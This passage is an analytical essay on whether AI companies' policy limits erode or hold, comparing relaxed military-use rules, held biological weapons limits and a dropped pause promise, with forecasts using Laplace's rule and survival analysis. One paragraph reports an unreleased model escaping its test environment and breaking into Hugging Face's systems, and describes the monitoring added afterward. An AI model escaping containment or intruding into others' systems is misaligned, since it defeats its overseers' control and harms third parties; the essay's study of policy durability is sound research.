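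Only the February 2026 rewrite cites rivals, which favours learning as the explanation, but these are the company's own reasons. A proper test would compare the dates of the changes with competitors' releases and have someone other than Anthropic classify the changes. The first row shows how hard classifying them would be. In its first year Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, then doubled the interval. Its explanation, that more time would give better tests, is plausible, but an engineer at NASA could have given an equally plausible one.

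The allowance for rivals fits drift better, because it grew from a footnote about emergencies into the policy's organising idea. But the 2026 version also has commitments that work in the other direction. Anthropic promises to delay its own model until it can meet a high standard if it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a very powerful model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Barkett and colleagues would need a rule for coding a clause that tightens under some conditions and loosens under others.

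The theory of normalised deviance fits the military case less well. It describes drift that nobody decides on, but the companies chose to rewrite their military rules, even when they announced the changes evasively. The closest example came earlier, when American military staff apparently used ChatGPT for paperwork while OpenAI's ban on military use was still in force.

### Limits that held or tightened

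Limits on help with biological and chemical weapons have held better than the promise to pause. Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve" its protections against such help whatever its rivals do. These protections include software that screens requests and answers, controls on who may bypass the screen, and measures against theft. The company also aimed, by January 2027, to find more ways around its own safeguards than hundreds of outside testers could, and it met that goal in October 2026.

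The record on nuclear and radiological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic removed both from its safety framework in February 2026 without explanation, though its usage policy still forbids customers to make them. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer think these risks could reach catastrophic scale. The ban has clearly survived, but it is unclear whether the company's programme for preventing this use has.

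Google strengthened its safety framework after deleting its weapons pledge. In September 2025 it widened the range of risks the framework covers (Flynn, King and Dragan 2025), and in April 2026 it raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version better overall but still dependent on Google's own judgment. If a company's military rules predicted its other rules, Google's safety framework should have weakened.

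OpenAI tightened its safety practices after an accident in July 2026, when an unreleased model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on the largest planned training run, and monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework. Either learning or public scrutiny would lead a company to revise its rules after an incident, so the rewritten text will be better evidence of learning than the pause.

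Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons remains the best case of a company keeping a promise despite known consequences. A less certain case is the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. Reports differ on what was delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to a model's release and limits on its use by staff, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the company pushed back the training of its next generation. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The share price rose about 7%, so the case does not show what Anthropic would do if investors reacted badly.

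In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The gap roughly measures how much of a limit a company wants only if its rivals must follow it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also suggests a remedy other than law. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take an interest in the practice. This mechanism is plausible while AI specialists are scarce, but it should have worked for military limits too, and it did not stop companies from relaxing them after 2024.

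### What theories of norm decay predict

Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes*, argue that a norm among states decays when some break it and nobody punishes them, because others then see no reason to comply. Military AI is an extreme case, since the Pentagon rewarded the companies that gave in. But nobody would reward a company for helping to make a pathogen.

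*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2020) distinguishes two kinds of dispute about a norm. Disputes about whether it covers a particular case can even strengthen it, while disputes about whether it should exist at all are more likely to weaken it. Google's staff were disputing a rule's scope in 2018 when they argued over whether Maven was weapons work. Hegseth attacked the rule itself when he argued that companies should not limit lawful military uses. Disputes about biological weapons are still about scope. Companies debate when a model becomes dangerous, but none argues that models should help people make such weapons.

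In *Why Norms Rarely Die* (2022), Percy and Sandholtz warn against declaring norms dead too soon, because norms that seem dead have often been modified or replaced. This supports the reading that the norm narrowed, provided that something identifiable replaced the old rule. OpenAI's three red lines are an identifiable replacement, but Google's general principles hardly are.

Torture is the discouraging precedent. *Norm Regress* (McKeown 2009) describes the erosion of the torture ban in the United States after 2001 as the norm life cycle running backwards. Officials challenged the ban in private, then defended their policy in public once it became known, which reopened a debate that people had considered settled. Treaties and criminal law backed the ban, but officials had worked around them largely by narrowing the definition of torture. This is a reason to watch definitions as closely as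 prohibitions. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it said was to match the threat better. A tracker that recorded only whether a prohibition still existed would miss such a change.

### Two forecasts that look better than they are

Suppose a fifth company has a limit on military use. Will it relax it? A simple way to forecast from a handful of cases is Laplace's *rule of succession*. If something has happened in *s* of *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next is

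(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that each case is an independent draw with the same unknown probability, and that every value of that probability was equally likely beforehand. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed a military restriction, so the rule gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that a fifth company would too. If none of the four relaxed a ban on helping with biological weapons, the rule gives a probability of 1/6, or 17%, that a fifth would.

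Both estimates are imprecise, even if the rule's assumptions hold. After four out of four, the underlying probability has a 95% chance of lying between about 48% and 99%. After none out of four, the range is about 1% to 52%, which slightly overlaps the first.

The counts also depend on which companies are included and how they are classified. The military count leaves out Amazon, which has kept its published limit on lethal functions. With Amazon included, four of five companies relaxed their limits, and the forecast falls to 5/7, or 71%. The biological count is secure for Anthropic, which made its rule more explicit, and for OpenAI, which still bans developing weapons. Meta and Google are unclear, because Meta published no list of forbidden uses for the agencies it exempted, and the pledge Google deleted would have covered biological weapons. With only the two secure cases, the forecast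 is 1/4. If Google counts as having relaxed a ban and Meta as having kept one, it is 2/6.

A bigger problem, which also clouds the causes of the change, is that the companies influence one another. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) weigh their safety measures against those of rivals, so that one company's weaker protections can justify another's. Four companies that copy each other carry less information than four that decide alone:

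| Independent cases the four are worth | Forecast if all relaxed | Forecast if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |

Because the companies' decisions are not independent, the forecast should also differ by company. A fifth American developer that competes for the same contracts is likely to follow the others, so even 83% may be too low for it. That figure may be much too high for a European developer with other customers, which may decide separately.

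People study military AI because its limits fell, and they bring up biological weapons because those limits held, so neither case alone is a good basis for estimating how often red lines fall. Suppose there are ten kinds of restriction, each adopted by four companies. The companies copy each other so closely that each kind either falls everywhere or survives everywhere, with a 30% chance of falling. On average, all four companies will relax three of the ten. Reporters will write about those three, and anyone who applies the rule of succession to one of them will estimate an 83% chance of falling. A sceptic who applies it to one of the seven survivors will estimate 17%, although the true figure is 30%.

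### Following every restriction from the start

A better design chooses the restrictions before anyone knows what happened to them. Klyman's list of prohibited uses, fixed in April 2024, works well for this. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere alone contain 161 restrictions. A researcher would follow each one to the present and record when, if ever, the developer relaxed it.

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, suits such data because it can include cases whose ending is unknown. The Kaplan–Meier method updates the share still surviving each time a restriction falls:

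new share = old share × (1 − number relaxed / number still being followed)

The seven developers that barred weapons-related content in April 2024 are a small example. Anthropic added an exception for governments that June, so the share that had not relaxed their limits fell from 1 to 6/7, or 86%. Meta exempted defence agencies that November, which lowered the share to 6/7 × 5/6, or 71%. If OpenAI's promise of "case-by-case exceptions", in force since 20 November 2026, also counts, the share falls to 71% × 4/5, or 57%. Amazon's limit remains in place. If the available copies of Stability AI's policy had ended in 2025, the researcher would stop counting it from then on. Only four developers would then remain when OpenAI relaxed its limit, and the final share would be 71% × 3/4, or 54%.

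The answer is quite different from four out of four. Google is excluded because its pledge bound only itself, and OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare" is excluded because it came three months before the study began. Starting the study in January 2024 would include the deletion, so the researcher should fix the starting date in advance. The 57% is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the Allen Institute for AI, Mistral and Stability AI kept their rules. If all three had relaxed them, the share would be 1/7, or 14%.

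With enough restrictions, a researcher could estimate how each feature affects the rate at which they are relaxed. A Cox model does this by comparing the features of each restriction, when it is relaxed, with those of all the others still in force. A common rule of thumb is about ten events per feature, so testing four features would take around 40 relaxations. The 161 restrictions are not independent, however, because one rewrite can change dozens of them. The usual remedy is to repeatedly draw whole companies at random, with repeats allowed, and see how much the recalculated result varies. With three companies it would vary enormously, which would accurately reflect how uncertain the estimate is.

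Companies can also restore restrictions, as OpenAI did in October 2025 with its rule on national security work. Studies should therefore keep tracking policies after the first relaxation and record any tightening.

### What might separate fragile limits from durable ones

Four features seem likely to matter. The table compares them for the limits discussed so far.

| | Military use | Help with biological weapons | Promise to pause |
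|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains if the company relaxes it? | The Pentagon and its contractors | Nobody who could ask openly | The company, which loses sales while it waits |
| Legal backing | No American law bans autonomous weapons | Knowingly helping to make them is a crime | Some laws require a published framework, but not a pause |
| Rivals | Most accepted any lawful use | Some use similar safeguards | Anthropic feared they would not pause |
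| Wording | Often vague | Clear act, unclear danger threshold | Unclear when it applied |
| By December 2026 | Mostly relaxed | Held or tightened | Dropped |

Biological weapons differ from military use on all four features, so this comparison cannot show which one matters. Other rules in Klyman's list can help separate the features. Twenty-one developers barred content that harms children, which the law punishes severely and no legitimate customer wants. Seven barred surveillance and eight barred medical advice, both of which have lawful customers. If developers were about equally likely to drop rules against uses with eager customers whether or not rivals had kept theirs, customer demand would be the better explanation. If they dropped these rules mainly after rivals had relaxed theirs, imitation would matter more than demand.
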